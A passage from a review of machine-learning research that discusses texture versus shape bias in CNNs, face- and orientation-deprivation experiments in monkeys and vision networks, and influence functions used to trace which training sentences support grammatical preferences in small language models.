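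But this doesn't prove that ResNet-50 used whole outlines. The network limited to patches 33 pixels wide, about a seventh of the picture's width, still got 48.9%. Many stylized objects are evidently recognizable from fairly small parts, and ResNet-50 might just have used somewhat larger ones. The smallest patches also kept a little information, since the network limited to them got 10%, which is twenty times chance.

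### Why ordinary training favours texture

The images in Stylized-ImageNet are artificial, so the experiment doesn't explain why CNNs trained on ordinary photographs prefer texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the cause in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They first trained CNNs to classify images with conflicting cues by either shape or texture. On large letters made of small copies of another letter, the networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so CNNs have no general difficulty learning shape.

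Hermann and colleagues then examined augmentation, the random changes a training program makes to each picture before every use. The standard program cuts out a random rectangle, which can be as small as 8% of the picture, and enlarges it. Such a crop often removes most of an animal's outline but leaves plenty of fur. When they trained on the centre of each picture instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and three other CNNs also shifted toward shape.

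Changes that disturb texture and colour had a similar effect, and the effects added up. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion added | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
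| Noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes made to more pictures | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Training three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Augmentation in general doesn't explain the shift, because rotating pictures by quarter turns left shape bias at 19.4%. Other causes that Hermann and colleagues tried mattered less. Replacing the network's convolutions with attention lowered shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. A network trained without labels, using SimCLR, reached 37.0%, but one trained with labels and the same augmentation reached 40.4%, so the augmentation was probably responsible. The shift toward shape also lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 percentage points.

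In a last experiment, Hermann and colleagues trained probes to identify the shape or the texture of conflict images from the internal activations of networks trained on photographs. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. In ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, the probes identified texture 80.9% of the time and shape 66.2%. In AlexNet, an older CNN, they identified shape more often than texture, 77.9% of the time against 65.6%. Yet both networks usually classified the images by texture, so they apparently made little use of the shape information they represented.

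### New shape features or weaker texture features

If a texture-preferring network already represents shape, training on stylized pictures might create little that is new and only make the network rely less on texture. The table above can't settle whether this is what happened. Most of the increase in shape bias came from additional shape answers, since shape bias would have risen only to 33% if texture answers had fallen to 23.3% while shape answers stayed at 11.7%. But the two cues compete in every conflict image, so weakening the texture cue could also produce more shape answers.

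Mummadi and colleagues tested this more directly by taking a CNN trained on photographs, freezing all its filters, and retuning only its normalization layers on stylized pictures. These layers multiply each filter's output by one number and add another, so they can strengthen or weaken existing features but can't create new filters. On 400 conflict images, shape answers rose from 63 to 130. A network fully trained on stylized pictures gave 144, so retuning produced about four fifths of the gain. The comparison is a bit uneven because the second stage of full training also included ordinary photographs, but most of the shift evidently doesn't require new filters.

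The same paper separates shape bias from robustness. Geirhos and colleagues had found that stylized training helps networks cope with noise and many other distortions, and they credited this to shape. Mummadi and colleagues compared several training sets on pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, frost and noise:

| First training images | Shape answers out of 100 | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
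|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the one trained on photographs, but did slightly worse on damaged pictures. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other network trained on altered pictures. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from the variety of styles and that shape bias is a by-product.

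Variety doesn't explain everything, however. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) trained two groups of networks on the same kind of conflict images but with different labels. A chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon was labeled "chimpanzee" for one group and "lemon" for the other. This control is well matched because both groups saw equally varied and equally strange pictures. On hand-drawn sketches, networks trained with shape labels scored 27.9%, against 24.3% with texture labels and 23.8% after ordinary training. On photographs of materials, texture labels did better, at 79.2% against 73.3% for shape labels. Learning to answer by shape therefore has a specific benefit on sketches, which have little texture.

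### Visual anagrams

A stricter test would make texture useless without setting it against shape. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues designed one in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), using pairs of pictures made of the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form either a wolf or an elephant, depending on how they are arranged.

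An image generator made the pairs by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. At each step, it predicted how to make the image look more like a wolf, rearranged the image's 16 squares, and predicted how to make the rearranged image look more like an elephant. It then put the second prediction back in the original order and added it to the first. After many steps, the same squares formed a wolf in one order and an elephant in the other.

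A network scores a point only if it recognizes both pictures in a pair. With nine possible animals, guessing gets one pair in 81 right on average, or about one of the 72 pairs here. Ignoring texture doesn't help, because the two pictures have exactly the same local patterns. ResNet-50 got 12 pairs right. BagNets got between one and four, which makes it unlikely that networks can succeed by using small clues where the pieces meet.

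Stylized training raised shape bias substantially but had little to no effect on the anagram score. The same was true of two other methods that raise shape bias, including training networks to resist small image changes designed to fool them. Doshi and colleagues also raised shape bias without retraining, by removing the conflicting texture from the background of the test images and leaving it only on the object. This increased the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as stylized training had on the original test.

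These results strongly suggest that stylized training mainly weakens the influence of texture. They may seem to conflict with the BagNet results, which showed that the network trained on stylized pictures uses fairly large regions, but the size of the anagram pieces could explain the difference. Each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a network could learn to recognize an ear or a wheel about 50 pixels across, do much better than any BagNet on Stylized-ImageNet, and still fail to combine the pieces of an anagram. Testing BagNets with larger patches on both datasets would show whether this is right.

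### Preference is different from reliance

A network's choice between conflicting cues doesn't measure how much it needs each one in ordinary photographs, where shape and texture agree. Suppose a network recognizes 95 of 100 photographs, 85 when texture is missing, and 50 when shape is missing. On conflict images, it gives 40 texture answers and 10 shape answers, so its shape bias is only 20%. Yet it relies more on shape than on texture, since it recognizes 45 fewer photographs without shape and 10 fewer without texture.

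Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that real CNNs are like this. They object that the cue-conflict test spreads the misleading texture over the background as well as the object, and that the texture often contains recognizable outlines. They also point out that people in the original study answered by clicking on icons showing the objects' outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose shape.

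Their alternative is to suppress one cue at a time and measure

retained accuracy = accuracy on suppressed pictures / accuracy on original pictures

To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shapes, such as the outline of an ear. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written names. ViT in the table is a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them by attention. CLIP is a training method that matches pictures to their captions.

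| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| ViT trained with CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy when images lose much of their texture, but only 28% when shuffling breaks up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mostly on local shape. They also find that the result depends heavily on the training method, since a modern recipe more than doubles the 28%.

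The two kinds of suppression differ in strength. In a check by Burgert and colleagues, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose much more accuracy from the shuffling.

### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. To put alterations as different as blurring a picture and bending it on a common scale, they estimated how much each one makes categories harder to tell apart. Measures of edges or fine detail don't provide such a scale, because shifting a picture by five pixels ruins its edge score without making the object harder to recognize.

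Their method describes every picture by a fixed set of measurements of its coarse and fine patterns, without using any of the networks under test. It then computes

J = spread between category averages / spread within categories

damage = 1 − J_altered / J_original

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.2, for example, the damage is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to suppress texture and bent them along a grid to suppress shape, each at many strengths, and compared the networks' accuracy at similar levels of damage. All five CNNs they tested, including ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from blurring than from bending. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

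Calibration may not be the main reason for the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed how they suppressed each cue. In a preliminary test at a single strength of each, with no matching, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blur than from bending. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under bending, but only 28% under fine shuffling. Shuffling and bending had reduced one measure of edge similarity to almost the same level, about 0.2, so how shape is disrupted evidently matters a lot. Shuffling creates false edges where the pieces meet, and blur removes some genuine edges along with the texture.

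The damage scale also depends on the measurements behind it. If they are less sensitive to blur than a CNN's own features are, the scale will understate how much blur affects the network. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to these alterations, networks, pictures and measurements. The most useful next step would be to calibrate the original shuffling and smoothing in the same way. Until then, the evidence that standard CNNs prefer texture when cues conflict is much stronger than the evidence about which cue they rely on more.

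Even the evidence on preference has weaknesses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that gives the shape answer 8% of the time and the texture answer 2% of the time gets the same shape bias as one that gives them 80% and 20% of the time. When they allowed answers from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, CNNs' answers matched the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. People also often disagreed about what the textures were.

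Kim and colleagues replaced the older test with one that presents clean shapes and clean textures separately. It scores each cue by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct class in the network's list of guesses. By this measure, texture accounts for 49% of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 77% on the older test. But the shapes come from ten categories, such as clocks, and the textures from ten others, such as strawberries, so the nearly even split may partly reflect how difficult the chosen categories are.

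### Current vision models

Ordinary training still tends to produce a preference for texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports this preference in standard networks trained on a small version of ImageNet, and a marked shift toward shape when language guides the training. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that models that learn to generate images are also much more biased toward shape than traditional CNNs.

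The order of training can also matter. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) trains networks on images that imitate how sharpness, contrast and colour vision develop from infancy to adulthood. These networks relied on shape more strongly than any reported before them. This method is closer to the animal experiments than stylized training is, because it changes what a network receives at each stage of its development.

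Large models trained on picture–caption pairs, or on pictures without labels, do best on the newer tests. The CLIP model in the suppression table nearly matches people in every column. Kim and colleagues tested three models of this type and found a clear shape preference in all three with their benchmark, but in only one with the cue-conflict test.

The best models come close to human performance on the anagrams. The most informative comparison is between two vision transformers of the same size, which classify ordinary ImageNet photographs about equally well (76% and 75%). The one trained on ImageNet labels solved 17 of the 72 anagram pairs, and the one trained with captions, SigLIP, solved 56. SigLIP's training must have taught it to use the arrangement of parts, but the models differ in both data and training objective, so the comparison can't show which was responsible.

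Doshi and colleagues also found part of the mechanism in DINOv2, a vision transformer that was trained without labels and solved 44 pairs. When they restricted attention in its middle layers to patches at most two steps away, its anagram score collapsed. When they blocked those nearby patches and allowed only distant ones, the score hardly changed. The transformer that had solved 17 pairs depended less on distant patches.

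## Withholding faces or orientations from vision networks

Stylized training keeps every object and changes only its surface. Researchers have also removed a whole category from the training images to test whether a network still develops units that respond to it. They usually remove faces, partly because a similar experiment has been done on animals.

### Monkeys raised without faces

In macaques, several patches of the temporal lobe respond more strongly to faces than to other objects. These face patches are absent at birth and emerge over the first five or six months. To find out whether the patches depend on experience, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) raised three macaques that saw no faces (*Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*). Staff wearing welders' masks reared them by hand and played with them several times a day, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room.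 Four control monkeys grew up in a normal social group.

Brain scans of the control monkeys consistently showed four or five face patches. In the deprived monkeys, responses to faces were weak, variable or absent. Arcaro and colleagues compared scans from different days to check whether the weak responses were faint versions of the normal patches, excluding areas that responded more to objects than to faces. The maps from different days correlated at 0.72 in the controls but only 0.02 in the deprived monkeys, so the deprived monkeys' responses formed no stable pattern.

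The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual system looked normal, with patches for hands, bodies and scenes in roughly the usual places and an orderly map of the visual field. Their hand-selective area was larger than the controls' (311 cubic millimetres on average, against 202), so a general weakness of the visual cortex can't explain the missing face patches. In 19 pictures containing both faces and hands, all three deprived monkeys looked more at the hands, while all four controls looked more at the faces.

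Arcaro and colleagues conclude that monkeys need to see faces for the face patches to form or survive. They can't tell which, because the deprived monkeys were already 151 to 225 days old at their first scan with pictures of faces. A weak early preference for faces could have disappeared by then, as the closed eye's connections did in Hubel and Wiesel's kittens.

An earlier study, *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces* (Sugita, 2008), seemed to show that monkeys have an inborn interest in faces. Sugita kept infant monkeys from seeing faces for 6 to 24 months. When tested with photographs, they preferred faces and could tell individual faces apart, both human and monkey. After a month of seeing faces of only one species, they were good at telling apart only that species' faces and had difficulty regaining the ability with the other's. The review *Face processing in animal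 models* presents this as evidence of an innate representation that experience later narrows.

Arcaro and colleagues object that neither the preference nor the discrimination was statistically significant in Sugita's deprived monkeys, though both were in the controls. That weakens Sugita's evidence, but a non-significant result from a few animals doesn't show that they had no preference. The tests also differed. Sugita compared faces with objects, while the analysis of the 19 pictures compared faces with hands. A monkey could find faces more interesting than objects but less interesting than hands.

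Later exposure to faces reversed only some of the effects of deprivation. In *The role of early visual experience on facial expression and identity tuning*, Sharma and Livingstone (2025) tested three face-deprived monkeys two, three or five years after they began seeing faces. The monkey with five years of exposure no longer preferred looking at hands, but the other two did. In all three, neurons responded to a mixture of faces and hands, and their activity did not significantly distinguish individuals or expressions. Sharma and colleagues later wrote that the monkeys acquired face selectivity after deprivation, but with these lasting abnormalities.

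### AlexNet without faces

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment on AlexNet in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*. They removed the ImageNet photographs in which a face detector found a face. Two people then checked the remaining pictures, and the researchers deleted any in which either person found a human or primate face, including partial faces, cartoons and artworks. They also dropped every category with fewer than 640 pictures left. The final training set had 662,619 pictures, about half of the original number, in 736 of the 1,000 categories.

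Xu and colleagues trained AlexNet on these pictures from random weights and compared it with the standard version trained on all of ImageNet. Neither network had an output for faces, so they attached new classifiers to the last convolutional layer and trained them on labelled pictures. One sorted pictures into faces and 204 kinds of object, and the other identified 133 people. They also looked for face-selective channels. A channel is one filter applied across the whole picture, and they counted it as face-selective if its average response was significantly higher to faces than to any of the 204 kinds of object.

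| | Trained without faces | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Faces classified as faces | 86.5% | 93.9% |
| Faces matched to the right person | 69.3% | 65.9% |
| Face-selective channels, out of 256 | 2 | 4 |
| Their response to faces, divided by their response to the next-best category | 1.29 | 3.63 |
| Stronger response to upright than inverted faces | No | Yes |

The network trained without faces had face-selective channels, but they were much less specific. Xu and colleagues suggest that features learned from objects can be combined to represent faces. For instance, a channel that responds to round shapes with dark spots might respond to a face slightly more than to anything else. Recordings from monkeys fit this idea. In *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues found that they could predict how face-selective a neuron in or around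 the face patches was from its responses to ordinary objects.

The same explanation could account for the odd combination of scores in the first two rows. In the deprived network, faces were less similar to one another and more similar to bowling pins, which were not a training category for either network. This would make faces harder to distinguish from objects but easier to tell apart.

The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher reviewed an earlier version of *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* for the journal eLife. She argued that the identification scores show poor performance in both networks rather than a preserved ability. AlexNet identifies about 85% of new face pictures correctly when researchers train it to identify faces. She also pointed out that the training pictures still included the faces of cats, dogs and other animals.

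The second reviewer asked for more training runs and for test pictures with better-matched faces and objects. The published paper reports five more face-deprived networks, each with one or two face-selective channels. These channels also preferred faces in a set of pictures that researchers use to find face areas in the human brain. A second architecture, ResNet-18, gave similar results, classifying 92.9% of faces as faces after deprivation and 96.0% without it.

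The published paper uses a downloaded network as its reference, despite the reviewer's request to retrain it. Besides the presence of faces, the two networks differ in the number of pictures and categories, and perhaps in training details. Some of the gap between 1.29 and 3.63 could come from these differences other than faces. A control run could remove 264 categories and the same total number of pictures, chosen without regard to faces.

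### Face-selective units before any training

Even an untrained network has some face-selective units. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, gave AlexNet random weights and showed it 200 pictures from each of six categories: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They treated each channel at each position as a separate unit, which gave 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. On average, about 250 of these responded significantly more to faces than to any other category.

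They measured the strength of the preference with a **selectivity index**:

index = (mean response to faces − mean response to other pictures) / √((σ²_faces + σ²_others) / 2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the unit's responses to each group of pictures. If a unit's average response is 6 to faces and 4 to other pictures, with a standard deviation of 2 for both, its index is 1. An index of 0 means no preference.

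Random weights can produce such a preference because random filters respond more strongly to some patterns than to others. Each unit in the first layer multiplies a small patch of the picture by random numbers, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. Units in later layers combine these outputs at random, so each responds most strongly to some arbitrary arrangement of light and dark. Faces share a similar arrangement, and among tens of thousands of units, a few hundred happen to respond most strongly to something close to it.

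If this is right, other categories whose members look alike should have selective units too. In one untrained network, Baek and colleagues found 465 units selective for faces, 772 for horns, 107 for flowers, 63 for chairs and 7 for hands. Of the 1,000 ImageNet categories they tested, 39 had selective units. Categories that formed tighter clusters in the network's responses tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59).

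Baek and colleagues tested 43,264 units without correcting for the number of tests, so some could have passed by luck, but too few to explain the 250 they found. Their threshold was p < 0.001 in a two-sided test, so if no unit had a real preference, about 22 would pass a single comparison in favour of faces, and fewer would pass against every other category. The selected units also responded more to faces than to objects when tested on four new sets of faces, including computer-generated ones.

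Baek and colleagues had matched the categories of pictures for brightness, contrast, size and position, which addresses another objection, that the units might respond to simple differences like these. They also tested two kinds of altered face, one with its parts scrambled and one that kept only the texture. The units responded to these no more than to objects, so they weren't just detecting eyes or skin. They could still be detecting a coarse pattern of light and dark that most faces share, which is what the random-wiring explanation predicts. It is fair to call the units "face-selective" as long as the term describes how they respond and doesn't imply that they represent what makes something a face.

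The untrained units also responded less to inverted faces. Xu and colleagues had treated this inversion effect as a sign of experience with faces, because it was missing from their deprived network. But units selected for their response to upright faces will tend to prefer upright patterns, so the effect can occur without any experience.

### Training can weaken the preference

Baek and colleagues then trained AlexNet on 500 ImageNet categories chosen by eye for having no recognizable faces. The average selectivity index of the face-selective units fell below its level in untrained networks, and so did accuracy at detecting faces from those units' responses. Some of the face selectivity that Xu and colleagues found after deprivation may therefore be left over from the random starting weights. To check, researchers could follow individual channels through training and see whether those selective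 for faces at the end were already selective for them at the start.

Training on all of ImageNet also lowered the index below the untrained level. The index rose only when Baek and colleagues added a labelled category of faces. The drop seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that channels were much more selective in the network trained on all of ImageNet.

The studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. Xu and colleagues divided one average response by another, which ignores how much the responses vary. Suppose training changes the unit in the example above so that its average response is 12 to faces and 4 to other pictures, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. The ratio of the averages doubles from 1.5 to 3, while the index falls from 1 to 0.8. Xu and colleagues also averaged each channel over all positions, so the studies counted different things. Computing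 both measures on the same untrained, deprived and reference networks would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### Removing the animals as well

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, tested whether animal faces matter. They used downloaded ImageNet weights in their first experiment, reasoning that ImageNet's faces are blurred. But the faces were not blurred until 2021, and Xu and colleagues had used older weights from the same software library as their example of a network trained with faces. The first experiment is therefore weak evidence about networks trained without faces.

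Their second experiment is more useful. They removed human images from Caltech-256, a smaller collection of photographs, and trained five CNN designs on what was left. They trained the same designs again after also removing the animals, which made up 48 of the remaining 244 categories. Finally, they froze all but the last layer of each network and trained that layer to separate about 13,000 faces from a similar number of objects.

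Removing the animals lowered accuracy on this task by only about three percentage points on average. The networks still tended to classify upright faces as faces more often than inverted ones, and the table shows the size of this inversion effect. Zhao and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures of objects that happen to look like faces. For these, the table shows how much more often the networks classified them as faces than they did ordinary objects. All figures are differences in percentage points.

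| Network | Inversion effect, with animals | Inversion effect, without animals | Face-like objects, with animals | Face-like objects, without animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 6 | 2 (not significant) |
| VGG13 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 6 | 6 |
| VGG16 | 8.7 | 8.9 | 6 | 3 (not significant) |
| ResNet101 | 26.5 | 17.6 | 13 | 5 |
| DenseNet169 | −0.3 (not significant) | 1.2 (not significant) | 9 | 11 |

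ResNet101 was the only design in which animal pictures significantly changed either effect. They made little difference in the others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that face processing can emerge without exposure to human or animal faces.

That goes too far, because the last layer trained on thousands of faces, most of them presumably upright. The inversion effect could come from this final stage, with the earlier layers providing only general-purpose features. The networks trained without animals also classified 24% to 41% of ordinary objects as faces when the objects came from a different collection. Six of the ten categories in that collection are animals, so some of these errors may be responses to animal faces. Others may have arisen because the faces and objects used to train the last layer came from two different collections, and the networks learned to tell the collections apart.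 The experiment does show that features learned without faces are enough for a classifier to separate faces from objects in familiar kinds of picture.

Leaving faces in the training data doesn't guarantee selectivity either. Zheng, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Testing the Possible Origins of Category Selectivity in the Brain*, trained networks on everyday pictures without labels and found response patterns selective for faces, places and food. In a network trained on greyscale pictures, selectivity for faces and places largely remained, but selectivity for food did not. A network trained on objects cut out from their backgrounds developed no robust selectivity for any of the three, although it categorized pictures about as well. A filter that removes faces may also remove the scenes around them, so a face-deprivation experiment needs to control for scenes.

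### Photographs at an angle

Rotating every photograph changes the orientations in a network's training data but, unlike removing a category, keeps the same objects in the same numbers. Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience*, used rotation to study why people and many animals distinguish small changes in angle best near vertical and horizontal. These orientations are the most common in natural scenes, so the bias could come from experience, but it could also be built into the visual system. In a CNN, the square grid of pixels might produce it.

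Henderson and Serences trained VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN, on ImageNet pictures rotated by 0, 22.5 or 45 degrees, with four networks for each angle. They gave every picture a round, faded border so that its straight edges wouldn't reveal the rotation. They also turned off the usual random left–right flips, which would have reversed the tilt of some pictures.

To measure precision, they showed the networks photographs filtered to contain mainly one orientation, in steps of one degree. They then calculated the **Fisher information** at each angle θ:

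information(θ) = Σ (slope of a unit's average response at θ)² / (variance of its response at θ), summed over all units in a layer

A unit helps distinguish 30 degrees from 31 if its response changes steeply between them and doesn't vary much across pictures at the same angle. It contributes almost nothing at the peak of its response, because the slope there is zero.

Networks trained on upright pictures were most precise near vertical and horizontal. In networks trained on pictures rotated by 22.5 or 45 degrees, the peaks in precision moved by the same angle. More units preferred the orientations that were common in training, and these units tended to be the most sharply tuned. If the pixel grid were the main cause, the peaks would have stayed near vertical and horizontal in every network. The grid or some other part of the design may have a small effect, since the deepest layers of untrained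 networks weakly preferred those two orientations. The preference was more than five times as strong in the deepest layer of a standard trained VGG-16.

The match was less exact in the deep layers, where precision peaked about five degrees to either side of the most common orientation and dipped at that orientation. The dip occurs because many sharply tuned units respond most strongly at exactly the common angle, where the slope of their tuning curves is zero. A theory in which the network preserves as much information about orientation as possible predicts a single peak at that angle. Henderson and Serences suggest that detecting common orientations may be more useful for recognizing objects than measuring them precisely.

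The bias appeared within the first 50,000 of 400,000 training steps. In the main test, it was absent or weak in the first few layers and grew with depth, but this pattern may depend on the test pictures. When Henderson and Serences used fine stripes instead, many units in the first layer responded most strongly to vertical or horizontal ones.

Unlike the stripe-reared kittens, these networks were trained on pictures that contained every orientation, only in different proportions. A closer parallel is *Mice use robust and common strategies to discriminate natural scenes*, in which researchers trained four mice to tell apart natural pictures rotated by 90 degrees. The orientations that best predicted the mice's choices also shifted by about 90 degrees. But the mice had grown up with normal vision, so the study tests what they learned from the task.

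### Why a deprived monkey and a deprived network can differ

Part of the apparent difference between monkeys, which needed to see faces, and networks, which did not, comes from what the researchers counted. A face patch is a cluster of many face-selective neurons, large enough to show up in a brain scan. Xu and colleagues counted single channels, and two weakly selective channels out of 256 would be enough for them to report a face module. A monkey with a few scattered, weakly selective neurons would have no patch. Recording from single neurons in monkeys before they have seen any faces would allow a fairer comparison, but Sharma and Livingstone made their recordings years after the monkeys had begun seeing faces.

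Monkeys also choose what to look at. Arcaro and colleagues propose that infants learn to look at whatever matters most in their surroundings, which repeatedly puts it at the centre of their vision, and that patches then form in the part of the cortex that handles central vision. The deprived monkeys looked at hands instead. AlexNet can't move its gaze, and its training doesn't make hands more important than chairs. Researchers could imitate the monkeys' experience by removing faces from the training pictures and centring many of the remaining pictures on hands. They could then train a second network on the same pictures centred on other objects. If face selectivity dropped further in the network trained on hand-centred pictures, competition from hands would be a plausible part of the explanation.

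Another difference is that face-selective neurons in monkeys first respond to objects in general and then, within the same response, switch to the details of faces, according to The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026). AlexNet passes each picture through its layers once, so its units have no such later stage. Deprivation might damage only the later stage in monkeys, leaving them with weak selectivity like AlexNet's, but the experiments on deprived monkeys described here don't test this.

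Monkeys, like kittens, also start from a different point than networks do, because a newborn monkey already has an orderly map of the visual field. The review *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* suggests that the monkeys' face regions stayed weak either because a critical period had ended or because the monkeys' visual experience differed in other ways. Researchers could test timing alone in a network by restoring the same number of face pictures earlier or later in training.

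## Finding the responsible data with influence functions

Researchers have to guess that faces matter before they can remove them from a training set. Grammar filters have the same limitation, so Misra and Mahowald could test only the related phrases they had thought of.

In principle, researchers could avoid guessing by deleting each sentence in turn and retraining. With 2.4 million sentences and a small model that trains in about 23 hours on one GPU, this would take over 50 million GPU-hours. An influence function estimates the effect of each deletion from a single trained network.

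### The formula

Let f be any smooth measure of a network's behaviour, such as its error on a set of test sentences. The estimated effect of removing sentence i is

change in f ≈ (1/N) × q · H⁻¹gᵢ

N is the number of training sentences. The gradient gᵢ lists how the error on sentence i changes with each weight, and q does the same for f. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradient of the average training error changes with the weights.

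When training has finished, the pulls of all the sentences on the weights should cancel out. Removing one sentence removes its pull, so the weights shift until the others balance again. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes this shift large in directions where the error is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. Suppose a network has one weight and 1,000 training sentences, with H = 2, gᵢ = 4 and q = 3. Removing sentence i shifts the weight by 4 / (2 × 1,000) = 0.002 and raises f by 3 × 0.002 = 0.006, so if f is an error, the sentence had been helping to reduce it.

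For a network with 67 million weights, H has more than four quadrillion entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to calculate scores for models with up to 52 billion weights. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, so two small matrices can replace the layer's part of H. For a layer that turns 768 numbers into 768 others, that part has about 350 billion entries, while the two matrices have 1.2 million in total. A final step corrects the estimated curvature in each direction that the matrices define.

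### Why the scores don't strictly predict retraining

The formula assumes that there is one best set of weights and that training reached it, but neither is true of most neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested five kinds of image classifier on handwritten digits, removing one random training example at a time. The correlation between the predicted effects and the effects of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 across the five classifiers.

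They traced most of the mismatch to three causes:

- Retraining starts from the original random weights, while the formula starts from the finished network.
- To make H invertible, researchers add a damping term, which also keeps the weights close to their current values.
- Training usually stops early, so further training would change the weights even if nobody had removed anything.

The scores agreed much better with what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.99. This response is how the finished network changes when an optimizer makes it worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they were.

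The formula's scores match retraining poorly partly because one example usually has a tiny effect, which random variation between runs can easily hide. Removing thousands of examples has a larger effect, but Bae and colleagues found that the formula's linear approximation then becomes much less accurate. Adding up individual scores can also miss redundancy, since ten sentences that teach the same thing may each seem dispensable. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the formula to groups, but it too measures accuracy against the proximal response rather than retraining. It therefore makes sense to use the scores to choose which data to remove, then retrain to check the choice.

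### Sentences that support a grammatical preference

Dai, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, using the corpus, filters and 15 grammatical phenomena from the experiments of Patil and colleagues. They worked in four steps:

1. They trained five Transformers with 67 million weights each on the full corpus, varying only the starting weights.
2. For each phenomenon, they chose between 307 and 462 minimal pairs and averaged an error over them. For one pair, this error is −log σ(m), where m is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. It is 0.13 when m = 2 and 2.13 when m = −2. Accuracy wouldn't work as f because it jumps between right and wrong and so has no useful slope.
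3. They scored every training sentence with EK-FAC, adjusting for the size of its gradient so that a few sentences with large gradients wouldn't dominate.
4. They retrained each model from the same starting weights without the 60,000 highest-scoring indirect sentences, and tested it on other minimal pairs.

Removing the high-scoring sentences lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points more than matched random removal did, with a median of about 12. The drop in accuracy on other phenomena averaged 2.2 points for those in the same grammatical category and 0.4 points for the rest.

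The table shows accuracy after removing 60,000 sentences of each kind. The examples come from the tests for each phenomenon. The last column also gives the removed sentences as a share of all direct evidence.

| Example | Matched random | High-scoring indirect | Random direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dress / dresses crumples | 93.1% | 89.9% | 92.3% (21% of direct evidence) |
| A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | 90.1% | 80.4% | 90.0% (13%) |
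| Jeffrey's sons are insulted / smiled by Tina | 86.6% | 80.8% | 84.0% (57%) |
| Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / suffers | 76.5% | 64.2% | 69.1% (87%) |
| No man has revealed more than / at least 5 forks | 72.5% | 40.1% | 71.3% (34%) |
| Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 83.9% | 42.0% | Too few sentences |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 50.7% | 6.3% | Too few sentences |

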